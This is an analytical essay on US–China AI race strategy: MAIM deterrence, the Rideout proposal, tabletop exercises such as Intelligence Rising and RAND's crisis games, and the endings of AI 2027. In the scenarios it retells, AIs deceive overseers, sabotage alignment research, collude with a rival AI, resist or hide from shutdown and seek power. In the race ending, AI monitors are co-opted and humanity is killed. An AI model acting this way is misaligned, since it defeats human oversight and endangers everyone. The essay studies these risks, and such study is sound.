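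The argument that rivals would sabotage or attack each other's AI projects starts from the premise that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. If the country instead lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore see any serious attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, whether or not the country kept control of it. They would also be able to disrupt the attempt, because leading AI projects need huge data centres and scarce chips, and their secrets are poorly guarded.

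A state would escalate its response in stages, from spying and covert interference in training runs to more damaging cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists energy infrastructure as a possible target. If every country expected this response, none would make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a standoff to emerge by itself but think governments must work to keep it stable. They recommend that governments explain what would provoke them, develop ways to check each other's projects, and avoid protecting their own so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The aim is to keep the standoff stable for some years, until countries can set up an arrangement that is easier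 to verify.

The name recalls *mutual assured destruction*, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. But nuclear deterrence is most stable when both sides' weapons would survive a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides' AI projects to remain vulnerable to one. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM therefore inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used the comparison to explain the idea and that the case for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That parallel is not very reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and China has hundreds.

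### Would the threat work?

*Detecting progress in time.* Governments can count data centres and chips much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In an example from AI Frontiers, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 after the company made up for modest hardware with better methods. Overestimating a rival's progress could be just as dangerous as missing it. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Spies would also have to watch many companies at once. According to AI Frontiers, this would probably be easier for China because American labs are less secure.

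How much warning rivals would need depends on how fast AI could improve itself. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis fears that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, while most projections are for months or years. In *AI 2027*, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes four months. Even that could be too little time for outsiders to notice. METR needed 11 weeks, with Anthropic's cooperation, to conclude that the company's progress had probably doubled, and foreign spies would have much worse access.

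Inspections could help, but RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* points out that a government can't prove to a rival that its own AI companies are keeping to a limit if it can't see what they are doing. The study recommends compute registers, licences, audits and incident reports as the basis for any such proof.

*Doing lasting damage.* RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr later summarised their argument, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the biggest data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

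In *AI 2027*, China is more vulnerable to a missile strike than the United States because it has concentrated much of its compute in one zone, though this also makes the compute easier to protect from hackers. American compute belongs to several large companies, so China would have to hit many more places. The Chinese zone is at a nuclear power plant, a far worse place for an attack than the remote sites that MAIM calls for. An attack on either country would leave its researchers' knowledge intact, along with any copies of the model weights stored elsewhere. It would probably only delay the victim, which would use the time to rebuild with much better defences.

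*Giving the rival a reason to stop.* Rehman and colleagues argue that halting AI development would leave a country about as badly off as being attacked, since it would lose its programme either way. If an attack had a 70% chance of success, a country that carried on would still have a 30% chance of keeping its programme. It would also have a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence first, it could probably prevent the attack.

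This objection is stronger against a threat to attack any advanced AI project than against a threat limited to one method. If a rival threatened to attack only fully automated AI research, a country could avoid that method and keep the rest of its programme. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even against a country that refuses to stop, because protecting its project would use up money and time, and its refusal to negotiate would show others how serious the country was.

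Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival should act only at *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research and development that runs without people, as opposed to research in which AI assists them. But research could speed up enormously before that point. In *AI 2027*, it runs at ten times its normal speed while OpenBrain still depends on its human researchers, so a rival that waited for full autonomy would probably wait too long. If the line were AI-assisted research instead, the rival would already have had grounds to attack every leading AI company in 2026.

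Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The analogy is weak because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI can take over research gradually inside a secure building. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that early acts of sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far. In *AI 2027*, however, DeepCent shows no restraint after the American cyberattacks, which are followed by military movements around Taiwan.

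*Avoiding war.* Rehman and colleagues worry most that each side would study the other's AI with growing paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The earlier calculation shows how this could happen. With an even chance of success, a loss of 100 and a cost of 30, a state would attack if it thought its rival had more than a 60% chance of gaining dominance. Suppose it also saw a 50% chance that waiting would let the rival attack first and do damage worth 30. If striking first would prevent this, the threshold would fall to 30%, and the rival could reason the same way. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when competitors would resort to such attacks.

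Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence. Without agreed rules, they argue, frightened states would attack anyway and with less warning, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war. Fear and poor intelligence would indeed exist without MAIM, but MAIM would also make attacks on data centres seem legitimate, and it calls for governments to leave their own data centres exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. That creates another risk, because Washington might blame China if Russia wrecked an American training run.

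MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage one another than as a way to keep the peace. Even the prediction is disputed. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated AI research could turn a few months into an overwhelming advantage.

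### Riding out the transition

The AGI Rideout strategy takes nearly the opposite approach to MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry hard to disable. China would then gain less from attacking, and the United States would feel less pressure to respond at once to every Chinese advance. Mueller also co-wrote the critique of MAIM.

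The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that could "ride out" an attack didn't have to launch its weapons at the first warning. On a September podcast from RAND (2026), Mueller said he would like to see a change from the Cold War repeated. In the 1950s the superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them, but by the late 1960s both had weapons that could survive one, and crises became less intense. David Frelinger, a former nuclear analyst, said the strategy would help leaders use time as an asset. They also compare AI development to "shooting the rapids", because staying upright matters as much as speed and governments have limited control over the current.

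Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has much in common with Rideout. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also improve its intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing and duplicating important parts of it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country can take control. He is more worried about a series of smaller disasters caused by terrorists or by AI acting on its own. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a case of AI acting on its own.

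But resilience can create its own security dilemma. If the United States suddenly hid, scattered and heavily defended its data centres, Beijing might see preparations for an unstoppable bid for dominance. Mazarr's promise not to attack would do little to ease that fear, because Beijing would worry about what Washington might do once it had superintelligence. Rideout could reduce this problem by protecting the industry openly and early, before either side thought the decisive moment was near.

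Another RAND proposal, *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), is to avoid committing to one strategy for superintelligence too early or too late, because either mistake would close off the others. In the video, released on December 4, Matt Chessen sorts the strategies into seven types, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions.

For Rideout, the critical assumption is how fast AI progresses. A doubling in the pace of progress, like the one METR found at Anthropic, leaves time to strengthen networks, spread out data centres and develop new defences. If AI went from superhuman research to superintelligence in four months, as in *AI 2027*, most of that work would have to be finished beforehand.

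## What players do in tabletop exercises

The arguments about deterrence all depend on guesses about how frightened officials would behave while AI was improving fast. Several groups have tried to improve on these guesses by running tabletop exercises, in which people play the officials for an afternoon and a facilitator decides what happens when their plans conflict.

### How a game works

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as free-form role-play and got formal rules a year later. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe the game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty offer to a naval blockade, and divides up its AI research effort. Teams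 commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and the facilitator then resolves them all together. If a team keeps its actions or research secret, the facilitator handles them privately.

The facilitator keeps a running score of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The facilitator considers these scores and rolls dice to decide whether an attack works, so a strong defence can still fail.

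Technical progress follows a *technology tree*, a chart of which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such an AI, another dice roll decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and a single failure makes the story end badly. If each roll had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the world would have an 80% chance of surviving one deployment but only a 51% chance of surviving three. A close finish is therefore dangerous partly because of how the designers wrote the rules.

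After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams put a lot of effort into verification.

### Racing companies and bad losers

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When companies made their research public, they almost always ended up racing. They poached each other's researchers and left safety work until late, or tried to get governments to pay for it. They also spent a lot of time telling both governments how important safety was.

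In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of the players already worried about AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people work on AI risk. These players still raced when their roles rewarded winning. Real executives would face stronger pressure from investors and rivals, but they would also have to live with the consequences. In some games, teams did pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

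In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from getting radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government working with its own country's companies. Players tended to start with cyberattacks, which could halt the leader's research or steal it. One side often led in AI while the other led in hacking, so one successful theft late in the game could change who was ahead. Some players went on to use troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons.

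The losing side felt justified because it had no assurance that its country would stay independent once the rival had such an AI. The facilitators came to see an agreement protecting each side's autonomy as critical, but they also saw that it faced a commitment problem. If China promised to let Western countries build their own advanced AI later, nobody could say what would make it keep that promise once it had won. Over years of running games, the facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could cause a war.

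They also noticed that military build-ups could be less destabilising than cyber build-ups, perhaps because everyone could see the military forces, while teams often built up cyber power in secret. One would expect this from the security dilemma.

In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to get control of the island's chip factories. The invasion set American companies back significantly and slowed AI progress without stopping it, but it usually didn't decide the game.

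Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. Government teams also tried to negotiate at the last moment, but generally failed to find terms both could accept. The format may explain some of this, because players know when the last round is near and real governments wouldn't.

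### Starting in April 2027

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts much closer to the crisis, in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights. The project chose this moment because it is the last in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project's *About Us* page reports more than 30 runs, each lasting four hours with 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists.

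Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. In others, the governments do so little that power passes to the leading company. China has already stolen an AI when play begins, so the games provide no evidence about whether it would attempt the theft.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game in which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI. About a dozen people took part, playing roles that included the American president, a chief of staff and a single representative for everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, and the AI he got wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's.

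Rolling dice is a reasonable way to decide the AI's values, since nobody knows what they would be. But the organisers set both the odds and the pace of AI progress. If most games end with superintelligence within a year or so, that is mainly because of the pace they chose. Adler also notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so the game may make a hostile AI too easy to beat.

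A person playing the AI can still make moves that a model of two rival governments leaves out. In one game, misaligned AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In another, the American AI went on strike after the government took over its company. It refused to help build better AI until people it trusted were in charge, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

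*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account of a game held in Washington, describes an AI that rebelled so openly that governments agreed to unplug the servers worldwide. Even with that agreement, the shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to fight it. In the discussion afterwards, they largely agreed that they had lost, but this was their own judgement, since nobody played out what the hidden AI did next.

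### A cautious America and a cautious China

Players have also tried two versions of the AI Futures Project's game in which one government is unusually careful and competent. In the first, which resembles Plan A, the policy in *AI 2040*, the American president takes the danger of AI very seriously and leads an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the careful one and considers both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players act as they expect their real counterparts would.

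According to someone who played both games, the humans easily won the first and the AIs easily won the second. The difference came from bargaining power. When the United States was ahead and proposed a pause, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise it would probably lose the race. When China proposed a pause, the United States could refuse and stay ahead, at some risk of losing control of its AI. Even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't back China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

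In the second game, the AIs gained influence by advising everyone who mattered and exploiting the conflicts between them. American companies missed their AI's desire for power because they had tested it for outrageous behaviour, which it avoided. When missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, Taiwan immediately became more valuable because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining computing power.

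The argument about bargaining power is plausible, but one player's account of two games can't establish it. Different players might have saved the humans in the second game. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. China had only about nine months before superintelligence, so a careful Chinese government that started several years earlier might do much better.

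### RAND's crisis meetings

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people play senior members of the National Security Council in a two-hour meeting about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the president's national security adviser. An expert briefs the players, they discuss what to recommend to the president, and then a second briefing changes the situation, usually for the worse. Notetakers record the discussion. Nobody plays China, whose actions come from the briefings.

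*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who stressed the safety risks were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement were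 believable, and they wanted the government to be better at assessing such claims.

The RAND payoff model would predict this, but the beliefs players already held could explain it too. Someone who has spent a career worrying about China might both expect AGI to be decisive and favour aggressive policies, without the first view causing the second. Predd and colleagues also do not report how many players took each position.

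The second scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks hit other countries. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories around the world.

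*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a tabletop exercise, which started in the spring of 2025. What players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to be ready to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed Beijing's help at once to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help.

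Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed players towards aggressive action. Some looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in 2026 could help in such a crisis if each side believed the other's message, but a government that had launched the attack would have a strong incentive to blame a rogue AI.

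In the third scenario, China uses an online influence campaign to exploit American anger about AI, including fears over jobs and safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these Societal Warfare games covers seven runs between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. They struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign influence, and often couldn't decide who was responsible in time to respond. They doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough.

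Players concluded that hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, whether or not the messages were convincing. That may be true, but the games are weak evidence for it, because no player represented the American public and the scenario assumed that the campaign would stir up unrest. The games are better evidence that officials would find such a crisis confusing, since players had only a few pages of events to interpret and a real crisis would produce far more.

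### Breakwater

RAND developed the game Breakwater to examine the choice to attack a rival's AI programme, which is not the main focus of any of the three RAND scenarios. The game covers attempts to slow a competitor by military force, cyberattack or other means beyond normal peacetime behaviour, whether to gain a lead or just to stop the other side from reaching AGI first.

RAND also wants to know how competitors' expectations about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. In the earlier calculation of whether an attack is worthwhile, a player who expects AGI next year will assign a higher probability to the rival being about to gain dominance than one who expects it in 2040, and will see less time for sanctions or diplomacy to work.

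The April 2026 paper on Breakwater presents "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, an appropriate aim for a new game. A handful of games might reveal a reason for attacking that nobody had considered, but they couldn't show how often real governments would act on it.

### What recurs and what changes

The exercises differ in size and in how much freedom they give the Chinese side.

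| Exercise | Runs | Length of a game | Who chooses China's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 analysed | about 4½ hours on average | Players |
| AI Futures Project | over 30 | 4 hours | Players |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 2 hours | RAND's briefings |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 2 hours | RAND's briefings |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | 2 hours | RAND's briefings |

Hacking is nearly universal in the two exercises where players act for both countries. Its popularity in Intelligence Rising is the better evidence because the players themselves choose to steal. They also seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer rules than military attacks, and they could carry out cyberattacks in secret. This matches the order of escalation in *AI 2027*.

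The side that is behind also repeatedly resorts to force, but how far it goes varies a lot. Some games stop at stolen research, while others end in nuclear war. An attack is more likely when the leader looks close to winning. In both Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots, people favoured drastic action when they thought coming first would be decisive. The exercises therefore support the view that beliefs about what the winner would gain can be as dangerous as the AI itself.

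Tabletop exercises differ in how the race ends, because each one's assumptions largely determine in advance whether a lead is decisive. In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn, since a breakthrough can spread through publication or theft. The AI Futures Project's games assume that AI speeds up its own development, so one system can get far ahead. In the Optimal China game, the leading company's AIs at one point used a little over half of the world's AI compute.

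Deals usually fail in Intelligence Rising, but one worked in the game with a cautious American president. The exercises can't show how likely a deal is, because the organisers can make one much easier by changing an instruction to the person playing the president.

### How far to trust the results

Many apparent findings come partly from the games' rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments usually reacted too slowly to new AI, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also found that elections distracted the American team, but the rules called for an American election every second turn. These assumptions may well be realistic, but the games can't confirm them.

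The moderator also has a lot of power. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris game of Intelligence Rising with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. A moderator who thought export controls would weaken China's army might have announced the opposite. Later, a team deployed an AI without being sure it was safe, and the AI escaped and killed everyone. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told TIME he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things could go wrong, which a game can give them even if it is a poor way to estimate the risk.

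The designers made AI progress in Intelligence Rising faster than they expected, partly to persuade players that real progress might surprise them. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. This makes their technology tree look better than it did in 2020, but it doesn't test their assumptions about war and treaties.

The exercises are least reliable as evidence of how China would act. Players in Intelligence Rising portrayed it as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more consistent. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But the players they watched were mostly Western. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight fully remotely, while the only one held in Asia was in Singapore. Many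 players were less comfortable acting as China than as a Western government or company. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, so there is little reason to trust how players portrayed China's leaders.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried another solution in *Red Kraken*, a game about a Taiwan crisis. Members of Congress played the United States against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and AI systems that manage logistics. The Americans spread out their defences, and the AI concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports. Using an AI means Americans don't have to guess what a Chinese general would do, but written doctrine may be a poor guide to what leaders do when they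 are frightened. Former Chinese officials would be better players if they could take part and speak freely.

Players' rank and experience matter too. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four Robot Insurgency games. The third game had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The exercises closest to real decision-making may be secret. Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he started a series of classified meetings in the White House Situation Room, where officials played American and Chinese moves against each other to see how an AI race might develop. He wouldn't reveal how they ended.

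The small number of games limits what anyone can conclude from the rest. An event with a 50% chance of occurring in each game would still have a 6% chance of never occurring in four games. Forty-three games provide much better evidence, but the records are patchy. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of them, and the study relies heavily on what three people remembered. They helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they compared notes along the way. The programmes also share some people. For example, Matt Chessen co-wrote the Two Moonshots report and gave feedback on *AI 2027*.

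No programme has reported using a control group. RAND could test whether belief in a decisive advantage makes people more aggressive by randomly assigning players to two versions of the same crisis. One briefing would predict that China would catch up within three months of an American breakthrough, and the other that it would never catch up. If players given the second briefing recommended far more attacks, the belief would be the likely cause. With only six groups, though, one forceful player could change the result.

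## The turning point and the endings

A *turning point* is a decision or event from which a scenario writer continues the story in more than one way, so that readers can compare futures with the same past. In a tabletop exercise, by contrast, nobody can replay the decisive moment to see where the other choice would have led.

The comparison is weaker in a long story because the writer makes dozens of further choices after the branch and can use them to push each ending towards success or disaster. Readers can see what might follow from each decision, but not how much of the difference between the endings the decision caused.

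Which branch of a race scenario is more plausible depends largely on how big the leader's lead is, how strong the evidence of danger is, who makes the decision, and whether the rival is offering a deal.

### Ten votes in October 2027

Most of these factors favour racing when the Oversight Committee meets in *AI 2027*. The US lead is two months, and the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Those who want to continue argue that slowing down would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme, though American diplomats had ignored Chinese overtures only two months earlier.

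The leak of the safety memo matters mostly because it shifts the decision about whether to pause from OpenBrain's leadership to the committee. In September, the leadership was interested in the researchers' case but unwilling to pause alone. By October, the decision is the committee's, and Congress and the public are watching.

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the ending. The committee slows down because of public pressure and its members' own fears, but both are also present in the race ending, so the scenario doesn't explain why the vote goes one way or the other. Treating the decision as close is reasonable with a lead this short and evidence this ambiguous.

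### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain does a little retraining and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about this research, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing answers, because a clear explanation might help them align it.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. The older AIs that monitor it are either obsolete or on its side.

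In the same month, with DeepCent three months behind, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI. Its leader fears that American AI could overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of misalignment. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he turns the offer down.

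This refusal may be a more important turning point than the vote. The committee had no serious offer from China in October, but in November the president has one and a slightly longer lead. That lead would give him time for a pause, but it also makes him unwilling to agree to one. Players reached the same impasse in the "Optimal China" exercise, where the United States could reject a Chinese proposal and stay ahead.

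Agent-5 then becomes an adviser to cabinet members, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this part of the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

In 2028 Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, tells Beijing the same about the United States. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. Both governments let AI run special economic zones with few regulations, and by the end of the year factories in these zones are making a million robots a month.

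The two countries make peace in 2029. They agree to replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both nations. It actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way of its expanding factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

Neither country defeats the other. The committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears DeepCent, and fear of Chinese weapons later leads American generals to let AI run much of the military. The final steps are the most speculative because they rest on human guesses about the strategy of far more capable AIs. A reader who finds the biological weapons far-fetched can still take the rest seriously, because December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any chance of controlling their future, more than two years before the killing.

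### The slowdown ending

In *AI 2027*, if the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain initially keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that half a million copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise.

The researchers isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each one the same detailed questions. Because the versions can't coordinate their answers, their lies contradict each other. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to understand an AI's internal workings and was hiding this so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

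The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English. It is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. It makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To make up for that, the president uses his powers over private industry under the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five next-best American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain five times as much compute as DeepCent.

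In December China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither government wants to look weak, and neither fully trusts the methods for detecting cheating, so they don't reach an agreement.

By January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work. In February the American president considers a deal and again rejects it, in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April.

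DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 in July and offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports this to the White House. The two AIs write a treaty that seems to give both countries almost everything they want, and they also make a hidden agreement that favours the United States. Both countries begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-enforcing AI. In 2030 the AIs help protesters overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

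The slowdown in this ending delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. OpenBrain has to solve alignment during the slowdown, and does so mainly between November and January. If AI makes alignment research 20 times faster, as it does other AI research, those two months would provide about 40 months of research at human pace. If progress on alignment depends more on careful human judgement, OpenBrain would have much less than that. Even in the story, AIs write most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and some researchers beg for more time.

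In this ending people keep control of the AI, through a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, that decides what it may do. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because they don't trust their allies, and partly because hidden loyalties are hard to build into an AI whose reasoning others can read. All members can also see one another's conversations with the most powerful models. In the 2028 election the committee gives both main parties the same access to AI, out of both idealism and fear of whistleblowers. Most Americans become richer, but a small group still controls the AIs.

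The slowdown ending is also a defeat for China's leaders, who lose power through a treaty they thought protected them. The story assumes they don't expect American success to lead to this. If they did, they would have a reason to attack before OpenBrain regained its lead.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither ending. They think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but reject many of the later decisions in both endings. They found the hopeful ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. *AI 2040* describes the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

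### When several companies are close to the lead

Both endings assume that one American company is clearly ahead. By early 2026 several companies were competing for first place, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes the story. In its version, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each only one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027. Agent-4 also resists when OpenBrain tries to shut it down.

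Competition makes a pause harder, because a committee that controls only OpenBrain can't stop the other two companies. But it could also make the danger easier to see. In the original story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, while in the new version companies release models closer to their best ones. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the writer says these releases, job losses and a "warning shot" in an intensive care unit make the public and the government more alarmed than they are in *AI 2027*.

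This version ends in a settlement between people and AIs. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog summarises it as humanity keeping Earth while Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, Deep-2, take the stars. Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes such a compromise, so those two endings aren't the only possibilities. If no AI can defeat all the others, bargaining may matter more than who came first.

### Plan A

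In Plan A, the policy in *AI 2040*, the turning point comes earlier, before AI has automated AI research. The deal is made in 2029, and without it AI research would be fully automated in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that superintelligence should take many years to develop, perhaps a decade, rather than one year.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese article about Plan A, sets out its main stages:

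| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones |
| 2030 | Most countries have joined a consortium that oversees AI |
| 2030–35 | The consortium holds AI at the level of top human experts while its use spreads |
| 2035–39 | The limit stays in place while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI and to check the result |
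| 2040 onwards | The consortium relaxes the limit and AI advances to superintelligence |

By 2035 AI does about 85% of all work, the economy doubles every year, and each American receives about $1 million a year from the government. These figures are among the least certain in the story, but they show that the AI Futures Project thinks countries can delay superintelligence and still become rich.

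According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the deal has four principles. Governments ban very rapid AI improvement through automated research. Companies publish what they do in the data centres where they train their best models, including their training methods and alignment techniques, but data centres that serve customers stay private. Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. If the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the compute they have built since signing it.

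Openness about AI training and other companies catching up both address the concentration of power in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. A small committee would find it harder to give an AI secret loyalties if outside researchers could see how companies trained it, and harder to dominate the world if dozens of companies had comparable AI.

The deal should also let companies accept less capable models for the sake of safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that this loss of capability, the "safety tax", and the effort companies put into safety matter more than the length of the slowdown. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain accepts a large safety tax when it replaces Agent-4 with the much slower Safer-1, and DeepCent catches up. If every company had to accept the same tax, none would fall behind as a result.

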